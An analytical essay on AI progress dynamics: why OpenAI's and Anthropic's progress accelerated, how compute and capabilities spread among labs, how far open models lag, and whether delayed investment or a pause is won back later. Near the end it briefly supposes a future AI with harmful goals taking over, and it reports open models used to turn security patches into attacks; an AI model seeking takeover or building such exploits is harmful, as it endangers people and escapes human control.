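In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that help from AI caused the speedup at either OpenAI or Anthropic. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the frontier advanced faster because OpenAI's models began improving faster, while Anthropic's continued at their old pace. Anthropic's pace increased by a similar amount in late 2025, so each company has roughly doubled its pace once. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for OpenAI's speedup, and Anthropic may simply have been later to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

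This fits METR's finding that causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Cotra accepts that several causes were involved at first, but reads METR as saying that AI is now the main reason progress remains so fast. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning should fade once developers have scaled it up, while AI's help should grow as models improve. About a year of data is too little to tell the two effects apart.

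### OpenAI's pre-training record

Reinforcement learning cannot explain an even sharper acceleration at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI published the *log-perplexity* of its models after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the test, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and its score depends on the probability it gives to "chocolate".

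*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's results for 13 models on the company's private code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

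If capability had followed the same path, this would easily be a jump. It is more surprising given the ordinary scaling law, under which steady growth in compute should reduce error by slightly less each year.

But the acceleration looks so large partly because OpenAI's pre-training had hardly improved for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored only slightly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through later stages of training.

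gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong writer, explains the whole change this way. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then quickly trained larger models on computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks any other explanation should have to beat it.

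If gw is right, the episode is a small example of an overhang producing a sudden gain. It was not a case of late recognition, though, because OpenAI's leaders already believed in AI's value. They had the money and chips but seem to have lacked a working way to use them for pre-training, and for a time reinforcement learning offered better returns.

Some of the acceleration may not be real. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some earlier progress and make later progress look faster by comparison. OpenAI also acknowledges it tested the models on a small amount of text.

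Broader measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but on many benchmarks a model can reason at length before it answers. A large improvement in prediction might therefore bring a much smaller improvement in finished work.

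Benchmarks could also be missing some of the gain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has since published its own pre-training curve, but Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such curves leave out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

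### How much credit late recognition can take

METR's estimates suggest that new investment directly explains little of the acceleration at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, each year contains an extra 0.9 years of progress at the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes 80% of that extra progress, or about 0.7 years, to AI's help. That leaves about 0.2 years for all other causes, including new investment.

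Late recognition may deserve more credit for indirectly helping to pay for the chips that AI systems need to assist with research. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, which helps produce better models and still more revenue. This revenue growth also reflects recognition, but by a growing number of customers over several years.

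New money probably also kept the older trends going. If the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and that cost grows 3.7-fold a year, the largest run cost about $20 million in 2022 and will cost about $50 billion in 2028. A small lab with a few committed backers could pay for the 2022 run. Without the investment that followed ChatGPT, the trend in training compute might well have flattened by now. Investors could therefore have made a large difference without causing a visible break in the trends.

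Nobody can check this against a world in which OpenAI never released ChatGPT. GPT-4, reasoning models, better chips and AI's help with research all arrived within four years, and each made the others more valuable. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is a limited substitute. Both could raise far more money after ChatGPT, so if funding had determined the pace of progress, their models should have started improving faster at about the same time. They did so about a year apart, which suggests that each company's choice of training methods mattered more than funding.

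The four years after ChatGPT are good evidence against the claim that recognizing AI's value always brings a capability jump within a year or so. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI had been severely neglected beforehand, because by 2022 a few labs had already been enlarging their training runs about fivefold a year.

The next few years may help show how much of AI's progress comes from spending and how much from AI's help with research. On current trends, the longest training runs will reach Epoch AI's nine-month limit around 2027. If training time then stops growing and developers do not add chips any faster, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Capability growth should slow too if it depends mainly on larger training runs. If capability keeps accelerating instead, METR's explanation will look much stronger.

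## Why new money can bring competitors and users instead of a leap

After ChatGPT's release, investment in AI rose steeply while the largest training runs kept growing at about their old pace. Part of the new money went to rival developers and to chips for serving users. This can happen even when everyone agrees that AI is enormously valuable. If many companies see that value at the same time, they compete for the same chips and customers, and there may not be enough compute for any one of them to advance the frontier faster.

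### Dividing the chips

Suppose that two labs share 100 units of compute equally, so each has 50. Then AI's value becomes obvious. Six more labs enter with budgets just as large, and chip makers manage to double the supply to 200 units. Each of the eight labs now gets 25 units, half of what the first two had:

$$\frac{\text{growth in supply}}{\text{growth in number of buyers}} = \frac{2}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

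If supply doubled again the next year and no more labs entered, the first two would only be back to 50 units. Larger training runs would have to wait until then, but frontier capability would not fall in the meantime, since the old models would still exist and better algorithms would still help.

Real buyers don't get equal shares. If long-term contracts gave the first two labs 30% each of the doubled supply, they would have 60 units each and the newcomers about 13 each. The leaders' compute would then grow by 20% while the world's doubled.

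Chip owners have reasons to split their chips among several labs. A cloud company that rented everything to one lab would depend on that lab's success. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and could have kept it all for its own researchers, but Epoch AI reports that Google has agreed to supply both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Investors who cannot tell which lab will win may also back several. In January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai both went public in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu put the two companies' yearly research compute spending at $141 million and $216 million, respectively, compared with about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. Money spread across many labs probably also buys less progress per dollar, because each lab has to repeat experiments its rivals have run in secret.

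### Serving users instead of training

A lab that attracts more users needs more chips to serve them. OpenAI's computing power rose about 4.5-fold in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that the share going to research and training fell to around half. If that share had been 70% the year before, for example, the computing power for research and training would have risen only 3.2-fold.

Labs with fewer customers can give more of their compute to research. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic spent about $1.50 on research compute for every dollar it spent serving customers. MiniMax spent about $3.70, and Z.ai about $20.

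But in 2025, customers also paid Anthropic about $1.8 billion more than it spent on compute to serve them, enough to cover a little under half of its research compute bill. Serving users takes chips from research now but helps pay for more chips later. It holds back training most during a shortage like the one in 2026, when a lab cannot quickly turn its revenue into new capacity.

### Copying a proven result

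A developer that knows a method works can skip many of the experiments that led to it. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending, so in the extreme case, a rival that knew exactly what OpenAI had done could match its models for about a tenth of that spending.

Followers seem to save much less than that, since MiniMax and Z.ai also spend most of their research compute on work other than final runs. MiniMax's share for final runs is larger, at 23%, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models, which makes it weaker evidence that copying saves compute. Denain and Wu treat the 12% as a minimum because they could not also remove the video models' share of the experiments.

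Others can still copy an advance quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute.

A follower can also use the leader's model directly through *distillation*, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This does not take much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

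Distillation works less well as the new model gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but not eliminate it.

These methods mainly move followers toward the frontier. A lab that only copies cannot pass the leader. Even if it understood a new model on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving during that time. To overtake the leader, the follower has to find something new or get more compute.

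### A lead too short to pay for itself

If rivals will soon copy a breakthrough and sell it for less, a company has less reason to pay for a giant training run. Suppose a run costs $10 billion and the resulting model earns an extra $1 billion a month until a cheaper rival appears. The company makes $2 billion if its lead lasts 12 months but loses $6 billion if it lasts only four.

The company does better if some customers stay. If it kept a quarter of the extra profit for two years after the rival appeared, it would earn another $6 billion and break even. Whether a very large investment pays off therefore depends on how long the lead lasts and how many customers care about having the best model.

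In 2026, many customers decided they did not need flagship models. The software executive Augusto Marietti told Axios that use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. OpenAI cut the prices of two of its latest models after business customers moved work to Chinese ones, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, suggests that American labs may have found the limit of what customers will pay for the newest model.

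Competition can also push a lab to train more. Epoch AI points out in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that rivals catch up so quickly that an advantage at any fixed level of capability is hard to keep. Companies therefore have to keep improving their models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software. Together, these pressures probably favor frequent, moderate steps over one leap.

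### Counting large models

Gwern observed that other developers imitated GPT-3 and caught up, but none trained a much larger model. He argued that GPT-3 was already at the limit of what an ordinary corporate research budget could pay for. Going much further would have taken conviction, which he thought OpenAI's rivals lacked.

The number of large models then rose quickly, from two trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to over 40 released in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*. If Gwern was right, the early part of this growth shows what companies do when they believe in AI enough to copy a success but not enough to exceed it. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if they fully recognized AI's value.

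In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its more cautious scenario and about 80 in its more aggressive one. It projected over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

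Counts of models above a fixed compute threshold exaggerate spread. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumed, the threshold soon becomes easy to pass, and the count rises even if followers get no closer to the leader. A better measure is the number of models each year that use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, which has historically had a median of only three. Epoch AI found that this number had grown by 11% a year since 2010, a rate that takes more than six years to double it, and even that trend was weak.

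Outsiders cannot reliably check the projection of 30 models, because the leading labs rarely disclose their training compute. The data behind Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open and closed models include no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI has checked whether a model's benchmark scores match those of weaker models known to have passed a compute threshold. As algorithms improve, a good score becomes weaker evidence of a large training run.

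The labs had enough chips to train thirty models with 10²⁶ FLOP each. One such run takes about 39,000 H100s for 100 days at 30% of full speed, so thirty at once would have needed about a fifth of the chips that the five best-equipped labs were using at the end of 2025. This doesn't show that the labs trained that many. GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times more training compute in each generation, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so one of the best models of 2025 probably fell below 10²⁶ FLOP.

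### How far behind the followers are

The time between a frontier model and an equally capable follower measures the spread of capabilities more directly than compute does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this lag for models that anyone can download. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking and other cybersecurity skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested individual Chinese models.

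| Source | Skills tested | Period or model | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
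| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The measured lag depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the date. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, probably because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. The table shows no clear sign that followers are catching up or falling further behind.

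If the frontier speeds up, followers can also fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. Epoch AI put the lag in 2026 at four months, or eight points on its capabilities index, which implies progress of about 24 points a year. If the frontier advanced twice as fast and followers stayed four months behind, the difference would be 16 points.

The Chinese developer Moonshot narrowed the gap with American developers on some tests when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, and came third on a broad index of capability, behind those two companies' best models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that Moonshot did this with far fewer resources, and that distillation from American models played a fairly small part at most.

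K3 was much further behind in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a test of 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

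### Money and chips are concentrating again

Compute that has spread across many labs can become concentrated again. In the example with eight equal labs, each had 25 units of compute. If they merged into two, each new lab would have 100 units, four times as much, without any new chips. At fivefold growth a year, that equals about ten months of progress. A government could order the same kind of concentration, and a lab whose revenue outgrew everyone else's could achieve it by outbidding them for compute.

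OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of about $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the entire generative AI industry in June. Every other company that mainly develops models was earning less than $1 billion a year at last report. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

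Anthropic is pulling ahead fastest. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* that the company's revenue passed $11.5 billion in that quarter alone. Accounting differences make Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy its models through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

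The ownership of chips has become more concentrated too. The 71% of the world's AI compute that the five largest cloud and internet companies held at the end of 2025 was up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. To see how evenly the labs themselves share their compute, one can borrow a measure that economists use for markets:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum s_i^2}$$

Here *sᵢ* is each lab's share of the group's total. If all the labs have equal shares, *N* is the number of labs. With Epoch AI's estimates for the five best-equipped labs at the end of 2025, *N* is 4.5. A 2026 deal moved the 300,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 1 from xAI to Anthropic, which would lower *N* to 4.2, a small increase in concentration, if nothing else changed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been adding chips faster than the industry as a whole.

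Most followers have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Huawei's new data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

In 2026, money and chips were becoming more concentrated while models a few months behind the frontier became cheaper and easier to get. The evidence for spread through copying and price competition is therefore fairly strong. The example of eight equal buyers fits worse, because the leading labs outgrew the newcomers rather than giving up chips to them.

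### Why spread can feel like a jump

Most people do not follow frontier AI. They notice AI when a product becomes cheap, convenient or reliable enough for them, and this may happen to many people in the same few months. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that its products had 1.2 billion. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion at some point in 2023.

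Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the quarter after coding agents improved in late 2025. Even if models stopped improving, You and Bye would expect revenue to keep growing for a while as more people adopted the existing ones. A steep rise in use can therefore follow a modest rise in capability.

Kimi K3 also surprised investors and AI leaders. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release "reset the AI race overnight". Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, Fortune (2026) reports, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for at least another six months. The best overall systems were still American. The sudden change was in the price of a model near the frontier and in who could have one.

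For governments, this kind of change can matter as much as a jump. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI therefore treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same hacking skills. By October 2026, Epoch AI had used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

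Rules based on training compute can miss such models. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. GPT-4 used about twice that much. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, falls below the threshold, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet it scores far above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and almost as high as GPT-5.

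## Whether a delay is won back later

When investors recognize AI's value late, progress may afterward be faster because they can draw on an overhang. AI could then reach a given level of capability only slightly later than if they had acted on time. *Payback* is the part of the delay that this faster progress wins back. If recognition comes three years late and AI reaches a given level of capability two years late, the payback is one year, or a third of the delay.

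Whether a delay is won back later matters to people who want to slow AI down to make it safer. If none of it is won back, every year of delay is an extra year to prepare. If most of it is won back, the delay gains little time overall and makes the later rise steeper.

### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano argued in several online posts and comments in 2023 that slow AI progress leads to faster progress later, because it leaves easy improvements undone and keeps the largest training runs cheap. Once people realize they have underestimated AI, they can make those improvements quickly and spend far more on training. He thought the world would be much safer if the first AI able to transform it took a $10 billion training run instead of a $1 billion one, since developers would then have less room to scale up further.

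He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents, a field he thought developers were neglecting, would slow later progress by half a day. He was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 of a day. By the same reasoning, about six months of a one-year delay would be made up later.

The delay is only partly won back because recognizing AI's value also speeds up things that take time, such as training new researchers, improving chips and building products. Christiano thought that if AI looked a year more advanced than it does, people would do all this sooner, but by less than a year.

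Christiano expected payback to differ between the inputs to AI. If every input ran one day ahead, AI would arrive exactly one day earlier and nothing would slow down later, so average payback across all inputs must be zero. Neglected fields have positive payback because they are easy to expand later. Christiano thought payback was probably positive for all software progress and for investment specific to machine learning. He put it well below zero for the number and quality of chips, which would mean that a chip advance that speeds up AI by a day this year speeds it up by more than a day in the end.

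He illustrated the argument by imagining that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and more, but worse, computers. He thought this would have made the world safer. Developers would have found it very hard to spend much more, and further progress would have needed a lot of skilled labor, which he thought would make it easier to regulate. AI would also have been using a much larger share of the world's computers already. Fewer copies could have run at once, and if AI had begun to improve itself, the process might have been several times slower.

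The price is probably too low. At recent rental prices, GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $28 million to $56 million. If the computing a dollar buys grew 1.35-fold a year, the same work would have cost at least 20 times as much in 2012, or more than half a billion dollars. But a higher price would strengthen Christiano's point that developers would have had little room left to scale up.

In another comment, he imagined that GPT-3 had appeared in 2010, ten years early, and guessed that AI would then have reached its early-2023 level in about 2018. The ten-year lead would have shrunk to five years, so half of it would again have been lost.

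Christiano did not conclude that developers should speed up, because he thought faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3. By 2023, more people were working to understand and adapt to AI, which made extra time more valuable. He also expected the next five orders of magnitude of scaling to come alarmingly fast anyway.

### Do early gains compound?

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture replied to this kind of argument. It argued that small early gains have large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential until a line of research runs out. It illustrated this with two curves, one of which started slightly higher and reached dangerous AI much sooner.

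In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the supposedly small gain was enormous, since it equaled all the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Another reader similarly argued that if a discovery brings AI in 10 years instead of 15, it must amount to five years of progress.

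Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to show that effects compound. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and the money grows by 20% a year, it will be worth about $12.4 billion after ten years.

Shah replied with the equation for exponential growth,

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC$$

where *C* is capability and *k* is its growth rate. If a discovery multiplies *C* by *m*, every later milestone arrives earlier by the same amount of time:

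$$\text{time gained} = \frac{\ln m}{k}$$

Suppose total investment in Conjecture's example is $20 billion. The extra $2 billion raises it by 10%, which is about six months of growth at 20% a year. Ten years later, investment is $136 billion instead of $124 billion. The difference in dollars has grown sixfold, but investment is still about six months ahead.

If the speed of AI progress depends only on the level already reached, a discovery that moves AI six months ahead keeps it six months ahead, even if growth is faster than exponential. One commenter suggested that early gains might matter more under such growth, and a 10% gain can then be worth much more time when it comes early.

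Shah's reply therefore answers Conjecture's graph, but it does not show that a delay is made up later, either. If every milestone moves by the same amount, none of the delay is made up. Making it up requires something that keeps improving while investors neglect AI, such as chips for video games. An early gain would grow only if it attracted resources that AI would not otherwise have had, such as new researchers or factories.

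A researcher at AI Impacts added preliminary evidence from past advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances did not seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterward, which fits a simple shift of the trend in time. But the data were limited and probably incomplete, and nobody had analyzed them with rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were also close to exponential, so they might not show what happens when a line of research begins to run out of possible improvements.

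### The case for momentum

Conjecture also argued that early success attracts more investment. When models became better at reasoning in writing, they impressed outsiders and customers, which brought in attention and money sooner. Early spending also pays engineers to learn how to use huge numbers of chips, which makes later projects easier.

Conjecture doubted that someone else would soon have found the same methods. Markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and before ChatGPT, few people worked at the frontier of machine learning, with little commercial pressure. Conjecture thought the field might have turned to symbolic reasoning or to small, specialized networks if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to scaling. In that case, a delay could last much longer than Christiano's estimate implies.

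Christiano had heard the argument from momentum and thought it was probably wrong. He said that both theory and the previous ten years of AI pointed fairly strongly the other way, but that the issue was not completely straightforward and would take much longer to settle.

Chip manufacturing clearly has some momentum. If TSMC had recognized AI's value sooner, the industry would have more fabs by now, and no amount of money can build the missing ones quickly. This agrees with Christiano's view that payback is negative for chips. He and Conjecture disagree much more about methods, which a developer can adopt within months once someone has found them.

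### Was ChatGPT worth $10 billion of investment?

ChatGPT was an early test of these ideas. OpenAI trained it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, and in early 2023 he defended that work against the charge that it had dangerously sped up AI. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

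Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, thought the effect was far larger. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, since he saw that as the only substantial difference from GPT-3.

Christiano disagreed on both points. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, was built for conversation and revealed how much language models had already improved. He thought people would have noticed the improvement soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought investment forward by a matter of months.

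He also complained that if ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion, then so did OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and many other causes, and together they would explain far more variation in investment than there was. He later noticed a flaw in this objection. Independent causes partly cancel out, so their typical combined effect grows with the square root of their number. If 100 of them each raised or lowered investment by $10 billion, the total would typically vary by

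$$\sqrt{100} \times \$10 \text{ billion} = \$100 \text{ billion}$$

and not by $1 trillion.

Habryka then explained his figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, that it varied by about 50% depending on the year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well products did. Product performance therefore accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT had to account for only 8% to 20% of that for his figure to be right. Christiano, who had not realized that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

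They still disagreed about the size of the effect. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought human-level general AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly toward building that kind of AI and thought ChatGPT might have made the race much worse.

Habryka's total for 2023 was probably too high. The five largest cloud and internet companies spent only about $150 billion on capital investments of all kinds that year. Another commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in AI. If so, $10 billion would have been a 20% increase instead of 2% to 5%, and Christiano might not have accepted it so readily.

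Habryka based another argument on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. If a good chatbot needed RLHF, the public might have underestimated language models for longer without it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, since earlier models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as much.

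### A model with a limit on supply

A toy model shows how the disagreement over whether a delay is won back depends on supply. Spending on frontier AI starts at 1. Once investors recognize AI's value, they can raise spending tenfold a year until it reaches a supply ceiling, the most that chip makers and builders can provide. The ceiling starts at 100, grows 20% a year before recognition, and doubles every year afterward.

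If recognition comes immediately, spending reaches the ceiling after 2.9 years, at a level of about 730. From then on, it can at most double each year, so it reaches 1,000 after 3.3 years and 10,000 after 6.6.

If recognition comes three years late and spending stays at 1 until then, the ceiling will have risen to 173 by then, which gives investors more room to catch up. Spending reaches 1,000 in year 6.0, a delay of 2.7 years, and 10,000 in year 8.9, a delay of 2.2 years. Investors have won back 11% of the three-year delay at the lower level and 26% at the higher one.

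Payback stops growing once spending has reached the ceiling. From that point, it is

$$\text{payback} = \frac{\ln(\text{ceiling growth before recognition})}{\ln(\text{ceiling growth after recognition})}$$

as a share of the delay. With growth of 1.2-fold and twofold, the result is 26%. The table shows what happens if the ceiling grows at other rates before recognition.

| Ceiling growth per year before recognition | Delay in reaching 1,000 | Delay in reaching 10,000 | Payback at 10,000 | Time to rise from 100 to 10,000 |
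|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 0% | 4.6 years |
| 1.2-fold | 2.7 years | 2.2 years | 26% | 3.9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 58% | 2.9 years |
| 1.8-fold | 2.7 years | 0.5 years | 85% | 2.1 years |
| 2-fold | 2.7 years | 0.4 years | 88% | 2.0 years |

When the ceiling grows quickly without recognition, late investors make up most of the delay, and spending rises much more abruptly. In the last row, spending takes two years to rise from 100 to 10,000, compared with 4.6 years if investors act on time. The delay disappears soon after spending passes 10,000.

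The delay at 1,000 hardly changes, because at that level the tenfold limit on yearly growth restricts spending more than chip supply does. Making up the delay therefore takes time even when chips are plentiful.

In the first row, the ceiling does not grow until investors act, so every milestone comes three years later, as in Shah's equation. A delay could even get longer if capacity shrank during the neglect, for example because factories closed and engineers left, which would be a strong form of momentum.

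Chips would have improved somewhat without AI. In an online discussion of Sam Altman's chip plans, one commenter imagined people ignoring AI for another 20 years while the cost of computing halved every two and a half years. Computing would then be 256 times cheaper, and a $7 trillion project would cost about $27 billion.

TSMC's revenue grew about 1.15-fold a year between 2011 and 2021. Multiplying this by a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in computing per dollar suggests that the ceiling might have grown about 1.55-fold a year without a rush into AI. World AI compute has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. Using these growth rates for the ceiling and AI compute, the formula gives a rough estimate that 46% of a delay is won back later.

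This is close to Christiano's guess of one half, but the match means little because the result depends on the model's assumptions. If growth in AI compute slowed to 1.8-fold a year once AI had taken most of the capacity used for other chips, 75% of the delay would be won back. The share would be lower if AI demand had already caused much of the earlier improvement in chips. The model also leaves out algorithms and the price increases caused by a rush of buyers.

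### What payback means for a pause

A pause in AI development could resemble a recognition lag, because developers would stop scaling up while other inputs continued to improve. Suppose spending in the toy model has reached the ceiling, and a government then freezes spending for three years. The ceiling keeps doubling every year, so it is eight times as high when the pause ends. If spending then rises tenfold a year, it catches up in 1.3 years, after growing almost 20-fold.

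In the first year after the pause, spending would grow as much as it would have in 3.3 years at the old rate. That would count as a jump if capability rose in the same way. Yet spending would end up exactly where it would have been without the pause.

Chip makers would probably not keep expanding that fast without their best customers. If the ceiling grew only 1.2-fold a year during the pause, developers would eventually win back 26% of the delay. A pause on both training and chip production should therefore have longer-lasting effects and end less abruptly.

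Shah gave two reasons to be skeptical of slowing AI down. Better chips and algorithms would accumulate, making it easier for a later AI with harmful goals to take over. Attempts to slow AI would also probably hurt the most safety-conscious developers more than their rivals.

Christiano was ambivalent about many kinds of pause, largely because he thought time would be more valuable later. Researchers will be able to study dangerous behavior in systems that actually show it, and governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. If *p* is the payback and *v* is how many times more valuable a later year is than a year now, then the net value of a one-year delay, measured in present years, is

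$$1 - pv$$

With Christiano's guesses of 0.5 for *p* and 2 for *v*, this comes to zero. If only 26% of the delay were won back later, the delay would be worth about half a year. At 85%, it would do as much harm as losing 0.7 years. Christiano thought *v* might be much higher than 2, which would count further against delay.

Supporters of slowing down can reject this calculation as well as its inputs. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the argument for racing almost a non sequitur. It argues that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building more AI sooner does not solve that problem. Soares has argued that the necessary research must be done in sequence. If he is right, a year of calm research now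 could be worth at least as much as a hurried year later.

*If Anyone Builds It* also points out that Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then tried to build far more computing hardware. His later plans fit the argument poorly, because using existing chips sooner leaves less capacity for a later surge, while building new factories increases the capacity available for one. This doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

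### Publicizing what models can do

If late recognition makes progress more abrupt, telling people about AI's abilities early could make progress smoother. But telling them early could also attract investment that makes dangerous AI arrive sooner.

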